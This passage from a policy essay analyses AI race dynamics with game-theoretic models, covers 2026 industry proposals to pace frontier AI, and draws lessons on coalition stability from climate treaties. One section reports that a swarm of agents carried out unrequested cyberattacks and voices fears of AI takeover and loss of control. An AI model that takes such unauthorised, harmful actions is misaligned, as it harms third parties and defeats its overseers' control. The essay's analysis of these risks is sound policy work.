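Lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and skill weighted heavily (µ = 5), the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In most circumstances, though, Armstrong and colleagues think the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge.

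Knowing one another's capabilities can make racing teams less careful. When everyone has this information, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so if the second team is close behind, the leader cuts its precautions almost to nothing. This is a problem for a coalition, whose members need information about one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Inspectors could partly solve the problem by reporting whether a state is keeping the agreement without reporting how close it is to superintelligence.

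The model assumes that losing the race is at worst as bad as a disaster, and it gives teams no option between competing and merging. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when two states would each choose to pause rather than race. In the paper's model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers, and the catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

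Four situations can result:

- **Harmony.** Both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause whatever the other does.
- **Trust.** Each state will pause if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt.
- **Preemption.** Both states race because they fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe. This is likeliest when the two are neck and neck.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway. The state behind it races, because the pause is its one chance to overtake.

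Nothing like subversion happens in the example of equal rivals, but it is probably what American opponents of a pause have in mind. It suggests that a leader's good example may achieve little when the follower is less afraid.

The severity of a disaster matters as much as its likelihood. The worked example counts disaster as 0, no worse than defeat. If disaster instead counts as −1, a loss as large as the prize, then at 30% risk a lone racer expects 0.40 and a state that restrains alongside its rival expects 0.425. Cheating stops being worthwhile at about 29% risk instead of 53%. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use, disaster would have to be nearly four times as bad as winning is good before cheating stopped being worthwhile. That is a modest figure for human extinction, but it may be too high for a crisis that governments expect to survive.

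Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause stable at lower levels of fear, so a credible promise to share the benefits would help. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because a state gives up less by pausing if the race might have no winner. Recent progress in AI therefore makes catastrophe more vivid but also makes victory look more attainable. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, and they cite open letters from scientists and polls in which most Americans favoured waiting for proof of safety. That is decent evidence about scientists and American voters, but weak evidence about the handful of officials in Washington and Beijing who would have to decide.

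### The Manhattan Trap

Some advocates of racing accept that superintelligence is dangerous and conclude that the United States must build it first. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two premises of this position and argue that it is self-defeating on those terms. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

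War is the first consequence they consider. To protect its nuclear deterrent, China might attack American data centres or chip plants before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to keep the war limited. The United States could escape this danger only if China did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought it could win. If China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race either. Secrecy would be difficult because data centres, power use and supply chains are hard to hide. If China thought it could win, the race would be close and America would have no spare time for safety. Chinese spies could also erase the American lead by stealing the model, and if they could not steal it, China would have more reason to use force.

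*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the paper, applies the concern to the Taiwan Strait, arguing that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

A project that survives all this could still endanger the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat every military on Earth would probably come from a very rapid jump in capability, since gradual progress would let rivals keep up. A rapid jump gives researchers little time to develop methods of control. If those methods fail, the state faces a system that is by assumption stronger than its own army. As in Forethought's scenario, even if the system stayed under control, the few people commanding it could overpower everyone else, including their own country, whose democracy the project was meant to defend.

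Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, both states get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the other state gets 0. (The numbers in the paper's table fit its definition only if the second state's payoff is read first.) With these payoffs, a state should show restraint if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think that checks on compliance could suffice even if they were far from perfect, and that fear of the race might make penalties largely unnecessary.

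The optimistic result about trust depends almost entirely on the numbers chosen. In the 60% version of the worked example, a state needed 73% confidence rather than 11%, and in the 30% version no amount of confidence was enough. The danger of racing alone matters most. Much of the danger in a race comes from haste, and a state whose rivals have all stopped has no need to hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that far ahead could choose complete safety and still win. The worked example gives a lone racer the same 30% risk as two racers, which is probably too high. If its risk were only 15%, cheating would be worth 0.85.

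Katzke and Futerman can reply that some of the dangers they describe remain when only one state is racing. Its rivals might still attack if they found out about the project, and capabilities might still jump too fast to control. The project would also still concentrate power, although this would be less of a deterrent to a leader in Beijing, who might fear a coup but does not lead a democracy. A state racing alone has time to be careful, so their case is strongest if superintelligence would be dangerous even when built slowly and carefully.

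Their argument also does not apply to ordinary competition. A government that wants better AI for its economy and armed forces, but does not expect a decisive advantage from it, accepts neither the premise nor the conclusion. Katzke and Futerman wrote that this was the dominant view in American politics at the time. They consider a treaty covering all AI infeasible and want controls only on projects aimed at superintelligence.

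### Disbelief and dread

Leaders will not accept restraint to avoid a danger they don't believe in. A government that thinks racing is no riskier than restraint sees only a contest. One such sceptic can spoil an agreement between two states, but a deal may still be possible. Suppose one of two equal rivals puts the risk of racing at 30% and the other puts it at 5%. The sceptic will accept half the benefits or more, and the worried state would rather give it up to 63% than race. The worried state can therefore offer the sceptic a larger share in return for slowing down. But the sceptic believes that racing while its rival holds back would be worth 0.95 of the full benefits, so it will cheat if it can, and the agreement has to rely on inspection and penalties.

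Overconfidence about winning can prevent a deal. If the risk of disaster is 30% and each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 59% of the benefits, and the demands add up to 118%. At that risk, a deal becomes impossible once both sides put their own chances above about 68%. A higher risk of disaster can offset this overconfidence. At 60% risk, even two states that were each certain of victory could find a division they both preferred to racing, since each would settle for 42%.

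Fear of a rival's victory is harder to overcome, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it defeats their own proposal. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead and either lose control or dominate the world, which American leaders consider equally bad. Racing looks less dangerous to them, so they race, even though this risks everyone's survival. An agreement could change this decision without guaranteeing Chinese restraint, but it would have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

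Anthropic's paper on two scenarios for 2028 expresses a version of this fear, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also takes seriously the risk of unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes. It warns too that progress held back now could arrive all at once later, before society has adapted. The essay still argues for preparing to restrain AI when safety requires it, and says that even temporary restraint would probably make a significant difference.

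States that dread defeat gain more from an agreement to stop racing. Suppose that defeat is worth −1, which is worse than disaster at 0, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model. At 60% risk, two racing states each expect 0 instead of 0.20, so both gain more by agreeing to stop. But a state that restrains while its rival races expects −0.40 instead of 0, so the confidence it needs that its rival will also restrain rises from 73% to 84%. The states with the most to gain from an agreement may therefore be the least able to trust each other enough to make one.

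### Promises that outlive the balance of power

The even split in the example assumes that whoever has the technology will share it. If the favourite builds superintelligence first and promises to distribute the benefits afterwards, the underdog will have nothing left to bargain with when it is time to share them.

An underdog may still accept some doubt, because it would probably lose a race. With a 20% chance of winning, it expects 0.14 from racing. A promise of 30% of the benefits would be worth 0.285 if certain, so it would accept even if it thought the favourite only about 50% likely to keep its promise. If the favourite offered the bare minimum of 15%, the underdog would need to be nearly certain that the promise would be kept. A more generous offer can therefore partly make up for weak credibility. Another solution is for neither state to build anything that gives it a decisive advantage,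 so that both can still punish a breach. That protects the weaker side much better, but it postpones the largest benefits, and the stronger side may see it as giving up a lead for nothing.

Hidden progress causes a similar problem earlier on. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the cheat goes undiscovered and is certain to win. At 30% risk, the cheat expects only 0.35 if the other state discovers the cheating at once and can go back to racing on equal terms. A 64% chance of such early discovery is then enough to make cheating worse than keeping the agreement, which is worth 0.475. But if the cheat already has an 80% chance of winning the race by the time it is discovered, it expects 0.56, so even certain discovery does not deter it. Inspectors therefore have to be quick as well as thorough, and how quick depends on how fast a secret project can pull ahead.

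Katzke and Futerman were fairly confident in 2024 that states could detect a superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres visible to satellites. They conceded that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the compute they needed. Political scientists have also found that states resist inspections that reveal too much else about their forces, which Katzke and Futerman consider a main reason arms control is rare. They expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, provided that states keep their largest training centres apart from the computers that run military AI.

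### The companies' offer to slow down

In September 2026 the leading AI companies provided a real example of conditional restraint. Two months earlier, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of their employees had warned that AI might soon automate AI research and accelerate out of control, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

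On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the same thing in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

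The essay proposes three steps, which depend on other people to different degrees. Anthropic committed immediately to the first, which is to give outside evaluators access like that of employees so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance. Amodei therefore offered inspection unconditionally but made the greater sacrifice, a limit on speed, depend on what others did. This is sensible in a stag hunt, because admitting evaluators does a company little harm if its rivals don't follow, and it gives them evidence that the company means what it says.

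Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. In an interview for *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), he called on the industry to put competition aside.

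Companies, unlike states, may break antitrust law if they agree with competitors to restrict what they develop, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or legislation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI was already writing "safety cases", reasoned arguments that a system is safe, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly. OpenAI could do this alone, and it might delay a run, but it falls far short of a common limit on how fast companies develop AI.

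David Sacks, a former Trump official, saw the conditions as an excuse. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. His dare is a fair test of sincerity if restraint benefits each company regardless of what others do, but a poor one in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, where a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might still refuse to do so alone. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but listed domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and Donald Trump's opposition as reasons why a coordinated slowdown would be difficult.

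Another complaint is that a slowdown suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Karpf agreed that unregulated competition was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself. The worked example partly supports his suspicion, because a favourite can sincerely want restraint and still prefer terms that preserve its lead, so its rivals have to judge the terms whatever they think of its motive.

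On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Over the month, support for such checks had held up better than support for a slowdown.

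By November Anthropic had begun work with its evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require evaluators at every leading company and impose speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence while asking everyone to be careful, and that the standards it hoped others would copy were "woefully inadequate".

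The disagreement is partly about how much the American lead allows companies to slow down. In September Amodei had written that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China, or the rivals would pull ahead. Armstrong and colleagues derived nearly the same rule, in which a leader whose rivals know its position takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to hold China back. Neither he nor Amodei expects the lead to last through an indefinite slowdown, and in September Berkowitz found no sign of a similar change of heart among Chinese developers. The American companies could agree among themselves to slow down for a while, but on Amodei's reasoning they would have to speed up again when China caught up, unless China had agreed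 to slow down too.

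## How many states must join and whether they stay

An agreement between the United States and China would still leave about 190 other states to decide whether to follow the same rules. Few of them could build superintelligence soon, but any could host researchers who wanted to escape the limits, or quietly lend computers to a member that was cheating. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied how free riding limits the size of coalitions, mostly for environmental treaties. They have generally found that without penalties, the coalitions that last are either small or require little of their members.

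### When nobody wants to leave and nobody wants to join

A coalition is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists developed this test for cartels. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) and *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco 1993) applied it to treaties.

Suppose the world has 20 identical states. A state that exercises restraint loses 5 units of benefit and makes every state, itself included, safer by 1.2 units (the numbers are invented). A state that restrains itself alone is 3.8 units worse off, so none will. If all 20 restrain themselves, each gains 24 units in safety and loses 5, which leaves it 19 better off.

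Now suppose some of the states form a coalition whose members decide together and restrain themselves only if the group benefits. With four members, each would give up 5 to gain 4.8 in safety, so they wouldn't restrain themselves. With five, each would come out 1 ahead, so they would.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
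| 6 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 7 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 19 | – | 22.8 |

Only the coalition of five is stable. If one of the five left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other four and they would abandon it too, so the state that left would get nothing instead of 1. An outsider gets 6 without restraining itself and would get only 2.2 as the sixth member. In any larger coalition, a member can leave knowing that the rest will carry on without it. The world therefore gains 95 (five states with 1 and 15 with 6) out of a possible 380.

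With 190 states in the world instead of 20, the stable coalition would still have five members, because five is the smallest group for which restraint is worthwhile. The coalition shrinks when restraint is more valuable. If each state's restraint were worth 2.4 to everyone instead of 1.2, restraint would be worthwhile with three members, and the coalition would stop growing there. Large coalitions form in this model when there is little to gain from them. If each state's restraint were worth only 0.3, the coalition would need 17 members, and each would gain just 0.1.

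States deal with one another for decades, so members could threaten to abandon restraint if anyone cheats, but the threat is hard to carry out. If one of 20 members quits, the other 19 still get 17.8 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so they will be tempted not to retaliate. A state thinking of quitting can work this out in advance. One of Barrett's two models covers repeated dealings of this kind and allows only threats that members would not want to negotiate away when the time came. In both models, treaties can do little to improve the management of shared resources.

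Members could also pay outsiders to join. A sixth member would need a little over 3.8 in compensation, and its restraint would be worth 6 to the original five, so they could afford it. But each of the five would then do better by leaving and benefiting from the others' restraint. Carraro and Siniscalco concluded that payments can enlarge a coalition only if some members first commit to staying. If the original five could do that, they could pay all 15 outsiders to join and still keep about 7.6 each. The need for commitment limits the usefulness of payments, since states that could reliably bind themselves would already have solved much of the problem.

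### Climate clubs

If each outsider faces a penalty of more than 3.8, all 20 states join. A state that joins loses 5 and gains 1.2 from its own restraint, however many others have joined, so without a penalty it is always 3.8 better off staying out. When all 20 join, each gets 19 and none incurs the penalty. A members-only benefit worth more than 3.8 would have the same effect.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested this idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions, each of which could choose whether to join a club. Members had to charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A computer search then let random groups of regions change their membership whenever every region in the group gained, until it found no more such changes. He ran the search for four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and 11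 tariff rates, from zero to 10%.

No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no penalty for staying out. When Nordhaus started the model with the states that had accepted binding limits under it, the coalition collapsed every time.

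A modest tariff can make joining worthwhile for the United States. If the price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined, then without a tariff the United States loses about $8 billion a year by joining, because it pays for its own cuts while most of the benefit goes abroad. With a 4% tariff, it gains about $44 billion a year by joining. Of that change, $16 billion comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs and $37 billion from the tariffs the United States would itself levy on outsiders.

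A tariff of this size enriches the states that impose it, but some penalties that an AI coalition might use would hurt both sides. For example, a state that refuses to sell chips to outsiders loses the sales. Nordhaus acknowledges that most sanctions hurt the states that impose them, and his results would be weaker with such a penalty.

As a climate club's agreed carbon price rises, the cost of membership rises steeply, but the cost of staying out remains the same. At middling tariffs in Nordhaus's model, a club that aimed for $100 therefore achieved less than one that aimed for $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. An AI coalition that requires companies to test their models resembles the $50 club, and one that requires them to stop development resembles the $100 club. Penalties large enough to get states to join a testing agreement may be far too small to get them to accept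 a halt. The regions with the most to give up also joined least often in the model. Canada joined in 88% of the runs with a tariff, China in 63%, and South Africa, whose economy depended heavily on carbon, in 45%. In AI, the equivalent holdouts would be the states with the most advanced companies.

Nordhaus found that every region preferred a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to no club, even the regions that would stay outside and pay the tariffs. Those regions gained more from other countries' emissions cuts than they lost to the tariffs. Outsiders might accept an AI coalition for a similar reason, if they believed it was making them safer.

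The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because Nordhaus would have governments amend trade law to forbid it. In practice, outsiders can retaliate against the weakest member. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), which examines decisions to restrict trade between 1998 and 2022, found that when Russia retaliated against coalitions that had sanctioned it, it picked one or two of the smaller members, which it was stronger than, though it was not stronger than the whole coalition. In the 20-state example, a penalty of 4 makes joining better than staying out by only 0.2, so a member will leave if it loses more than 0.2 to retaliation. Penalties therefore have to exceed the minimum by enough to offset those losses.

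Members must also be willing to impose the penalty on a trading partner that refuses to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus offered the club as an extended example, not a draft treaty, and warned that it could damage the open trading system.

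### Fear of an unknown threshold

In the 20-state example, each act of restraint adds the same amount of safety, but some dangers may arrive all at once when the world crosses a threshold. If states know where the threshold is, free riding can disappear, because any state that shirks brings the disaster on itself and everyone else. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when avoiding the threshold is clearly worth the cost.

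Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten tokens at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every token contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost about €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding. The experiment had four versions, with ten groups in each.

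| Threshold (tokens) | Loss if the group falls short | Average contributed | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold destroyed cooperation. The payoffs explain why. When the threshold is exactly 150 and everyone else has contributed 15 tokens, a player who holds back one token saves €1 and loses more than €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each token in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05, but the token costs its contributor €1. The ten players together gain €2 from each token,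 so they should keep contributing until the total reaches 200, but no single player has a reason to.

Talking did not help the groups that faced an uncertain threshold. They proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 tokens on average, but gave less than half of that. About four in five of their members contributed less than they had pledged. Where the players knew the threshold, 98% kept or exceeded their pledges. The two groups that still failed did so because one person in each gave far less than promised.

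AI looks more like the versions with an uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, and plausible answers cover a wide range. The students knew that a threshold existed and could see the odds, while governments disagree about whether there is one. Better science could help if it narrowed the range enough. Barrett and Dannenberg's later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is small and fails when it is large, with a sharp change around a dividing line. With the payoffs of the original game, the line falls where the range is about 16 tokens wide, since each extra token is then worth roughly its €1 price to the player who buys it. A range of 100 tokens would have to shrink by more than four-fifths to reach that line.

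Governments could also set a limit themselves, such as a cap on the compute used to train a model, well below any level they think dangerous. That would give inspectors something to measure. But a state would know in advance that it could probably exceed the cap by 10% without suffering a disaster, so the agreement would still need penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg also recommend penalties for climate agreements, citing the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with states that stayed out.

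It is unclear how far an experiment with students playing for a few euros applies to governments. The players were equals, played once and could not punish one another. The result is still useful because the payoffs predict it so well, and players who departed from the prediction were more generous. More than a third of those facing an uncertain threshold gave exactly ten tokens, the number they could buy cheaply, although in theory they should have given nothing. States might similarly adopt inexpensive precautions, such as testing and incident reports, without much enforcement, but refuse expensive ones.

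### Unequal states and reckless projects

States are far less equal in AI than the students were. Suppose that universal restraint is still worth 24 to each of the 20 states and still costs 100 in total, but each state's share of the cost, and of the safety it provides, matches its share of the world's compute. The United States, with 75% of the compute, then bears a cost of 75 and loses 51 even if every state joins. If it stays out while the others restrain, it gains 6 and bears none of the cost. A penalty would therefore have to exceed 57 to make it join, 15 times the penalty needed when the states were equal. The other 19 states would together gain 431 from universal restraint and could in principle compensate the United States.

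This example assumes that the United States values safety as much as a small state does, which may be wrong. The United States has more wealth to lose in a disaster, and Nordhaus's analysis implies that larger countries do more on their own because they suffer more of the damage they cause. If the United States valued safety four times as highly as the other states, the penalty needed to make it join would fall from 57 to 3. Whether it joins may therefore depend more on how seriously it takes the danger than on anything a coalition can do to it.

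The benefit of restraint may also depend on every state taking part, rather than growing with each state that joins, as these examples assume. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the institute's treaty against superintelligence, warns that one incautious project outside the agreement could cancel the sacrifices of every state inside it. Suppose that restraint is worth 24 to each of the 20 states if all of them restrain and nothing if even one does not. No state can then free ride, because dropping out would destroy the benefit it hoped to enjoy, so universal restraint is stable without any penalty.

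The coalition also becomes fragile when many states must hold back. A state that sacrifices 5 for a chance of 24 must think it at least 21% likely that all 19 others will hold back. If it judges each of them separately, and their decisions are independent, it must be about 92% sure of each one. At 90%, it would no longer hold back itself. If only two states could build superintelligence, each would need to be just 21% sure of the other. The number of states that could do serious harm therefore matters much more than the total number of states, and a coalition is easier to sustain if it can limit how many have that ability.

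The MIRI team would have the coalition control advanced chips and the machines that make them, so that most outsiders could not train a dangerous model. It concedes that better algorithms could eventually reduce the need for chips, but expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. If it is right, most states could stay outside without endangering the agreement. But a holdout with its own chips would have a strong bargaining position. In the example where one state can ruin everything, the holdout's signature is worth 19 to each of the other 19 states, or 361 in total, and it could demand much of that for itself.

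Bargains over such sums can be unstable even among members. In Nordhaus's example, three regions share a gain of 300 equally, but a majority can change the split. Two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, the third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. He therefore preferred a single rule for everyone, such as a carbon price, to a separately negotiated target for each country. A uniform testing rule or compute cap would have the same advantage in AI, but it would be hard to combine with the special terms that the most powerful states are likely to want.

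Members also have to pay to monitor countries outside the coalition. The MIRI team notes that this burden is heaviest early on, when there are many outsiders and few members to share it, and that it may discourage smaller countries in particular from joining. The team proposes that the large founding states pay for most of the monitoring.

To discourage departures, the team's draft would give any withdrawing state 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. The remaining members could still act against it afterwards if it raced to do so. In the stability test, this lowers a state's expected gain from leaving, but how much depends on the members' ability to enforce the rule. The team cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as an example of how the world can punish such a state, but North Korea accepted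 the punishment and built nuclear weapons.

### Waiting for enough signatures

The first few states to join a coalition take on its burdens before it is strong enough to influence anyone else. Treaties often deal with this through a minimum-participation clause, which means the agreement binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. The treaty on marine life in the high seas required 60 ratifications. *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (Karsu, 2026) reports that Morocco supplied the sixtieth and that the treaty took effect 120 days later, on 17 January 2026.

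A minimum-membership clause is especially useful when penalties grow with membership. Suppose that in the 20-state example each member can inflict a loss of 0.3 on each outsider. Twelve members can inflict 3.6, which is less than the 3.8 a state saves by staying out, while 13 can inflict 3.9. A coalition of 14 holds together because a member that left would face the other 13, and every remaining outsider has a reason to join. A coalition of 13 or fewer can unravel. If the treaty takes effect only at 14, a state risks nothing by signing early, because its obligations begin only once enough others have signed to make membership worthwhile.

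Requiring all 20 states to sign would prevent free riding only if the first 19 refused to go ahead without the last one. But each of the 19 would gain 17.8 by going ahead, and the last state knows it. If they do wait, they give that state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it, and 30 years later it still hasn't.

Alex Amadori and colleagues propose a treaty against superintelligence that middle powers could start without either superpower. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population, regardless of how many states had joined. They think these thresholds are high enough for members to put meaningful pressure on the superpowers and low enough to reach without them. Waiting until then would spare members from making large sacrifices or provoking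 anyone while they were too weak to have much effect.

A real group of states gives some idea of how demanding the clause is. In September 2026, leaders or ministers of 20 states and the president of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks for independent testing and common standards. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Türkiye and South Africa, and are roughly the kind of states Amadori and his colleagues have in mind. The statement does not commit any of them to anything like Amadori's treaty.

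According to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), the world produced $118.4 trillion in 2025. The 20 states produced about $18.3 trillion of that, or 15.4%. In April, the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecast world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026, and the fund has since raised this to about $128 trillion. The 20 states would produce $20.2 trillion of the revised total, or 15.8%. These states have around 500 million people, about 6% of the world's population. The signatories would therefore fail both halves of the clause, the economic half narrowly and the population half by a wide margin.

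The table compares them with some other groups, using the later IMF forecast and approximate populations.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Would the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 signatory states | 16% | 6% | No |
| The 20 and the rest of the EU | 25% | 9% | No |
| The 20 and India | 19% | 24% | No |
| The 20, the rest of the EU and India | 28% | 27% | Yes |
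| The G7 | 43% | 10% | No |
| The United States and China | 42% | 21% | Yes |

The European Commission's president signed too, but that did not commit the EU's other members. Even with all of them, the group would have less than half the people it needs. India alone would more than make up the difference. It has something close to a veto, because without India or a superpower the group would need several of the next most populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together. The population requirement prevents rich countries from starting the treaty by themselves, which should make it look more legitimate to the rest of the world.

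It is harder to judge whether 20% is enough. In the 20-state example, 20% would be four members, and each would have to inflict a loss of almost 1.3 on every outsider, instead of 0.3, to keep the other three from leaving. Real coalitions could manage with fewer members if outsiders depended heavily on them for trade. But a treaty that took effect too early would leave its members with the disadvantages of restraint and too weak to bring in anyone else, which the clause is meant to prevent.

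GDP and population are also poor measures of a coalition's weight in AI. A group without the United States or China could pass both tests and still contain almost none of the companies that need rules. The Netherlands, by contrast, produces about 1% of world GDP but is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A clause that counted control over the chip supply would better measure the coalition's power over outsiders, but a state as hard to replace as the Netherlands could then delay the whole treaty by withholding its signature.

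## What members gain by joining

In the 20-state example, a members-only benefit worth more than 3.8 to each state brings everyone in without any penalty. If states bear the burden of restraint every year, though, the benefit also has to come every year. A coalition that supplied a benefit worth 4 each year could stop if a member cheated, but it would have no hold over a member that had already received a one-time benefit worth 38 on joining.

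### What a coalition has to offer

| Reward | Who supplies it | Cost to the supplier | States it would attract most | If a member cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Mostly American companies, with Washington's consent | Little money, since users pay, but more chances of misuse | Rich states with no leading AI company | Access can end within hours if the supplier runs the model |
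| Supervised compute | States and companies that make or own advanced chips | Chips it could have used itself, and perhaps a new rival | States with money or energy but few chips | Remote access can end at once, but delivered chips are hard to recover |
| A share of revenue or of a joint project | States whose companies earn the most | Possibly enormous sums | Poor states, and states that expect to lose a race | Payments can stop, but money and knowledge already received remain |
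| A vote on rules | The leading states | Freedom to act alone | Middle powers, and China if it joined | Other members can suspend the vote |
| Safety expertise | AI companies and government testing institutes | Staff time and some secrets | States setting up AI regulators | Help can stop, but the lessons remain |
| Protection against AI-enabled attack | Companies whose models find software flaws, and intelligence agencies | Warnings may reveal what the supplier knows | Almost every state | Help can stop, but repaired software stays repaired |

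The supplier can give members access to a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, by running it on its own servers and answering their requests, or by handing over the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished model. Nobody can recall a copied file, so only the first arrangement gives the coalition lasting leverage over members. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute. This may work better for states that want practical benefits, such as better hospitals, than for states that want independence.

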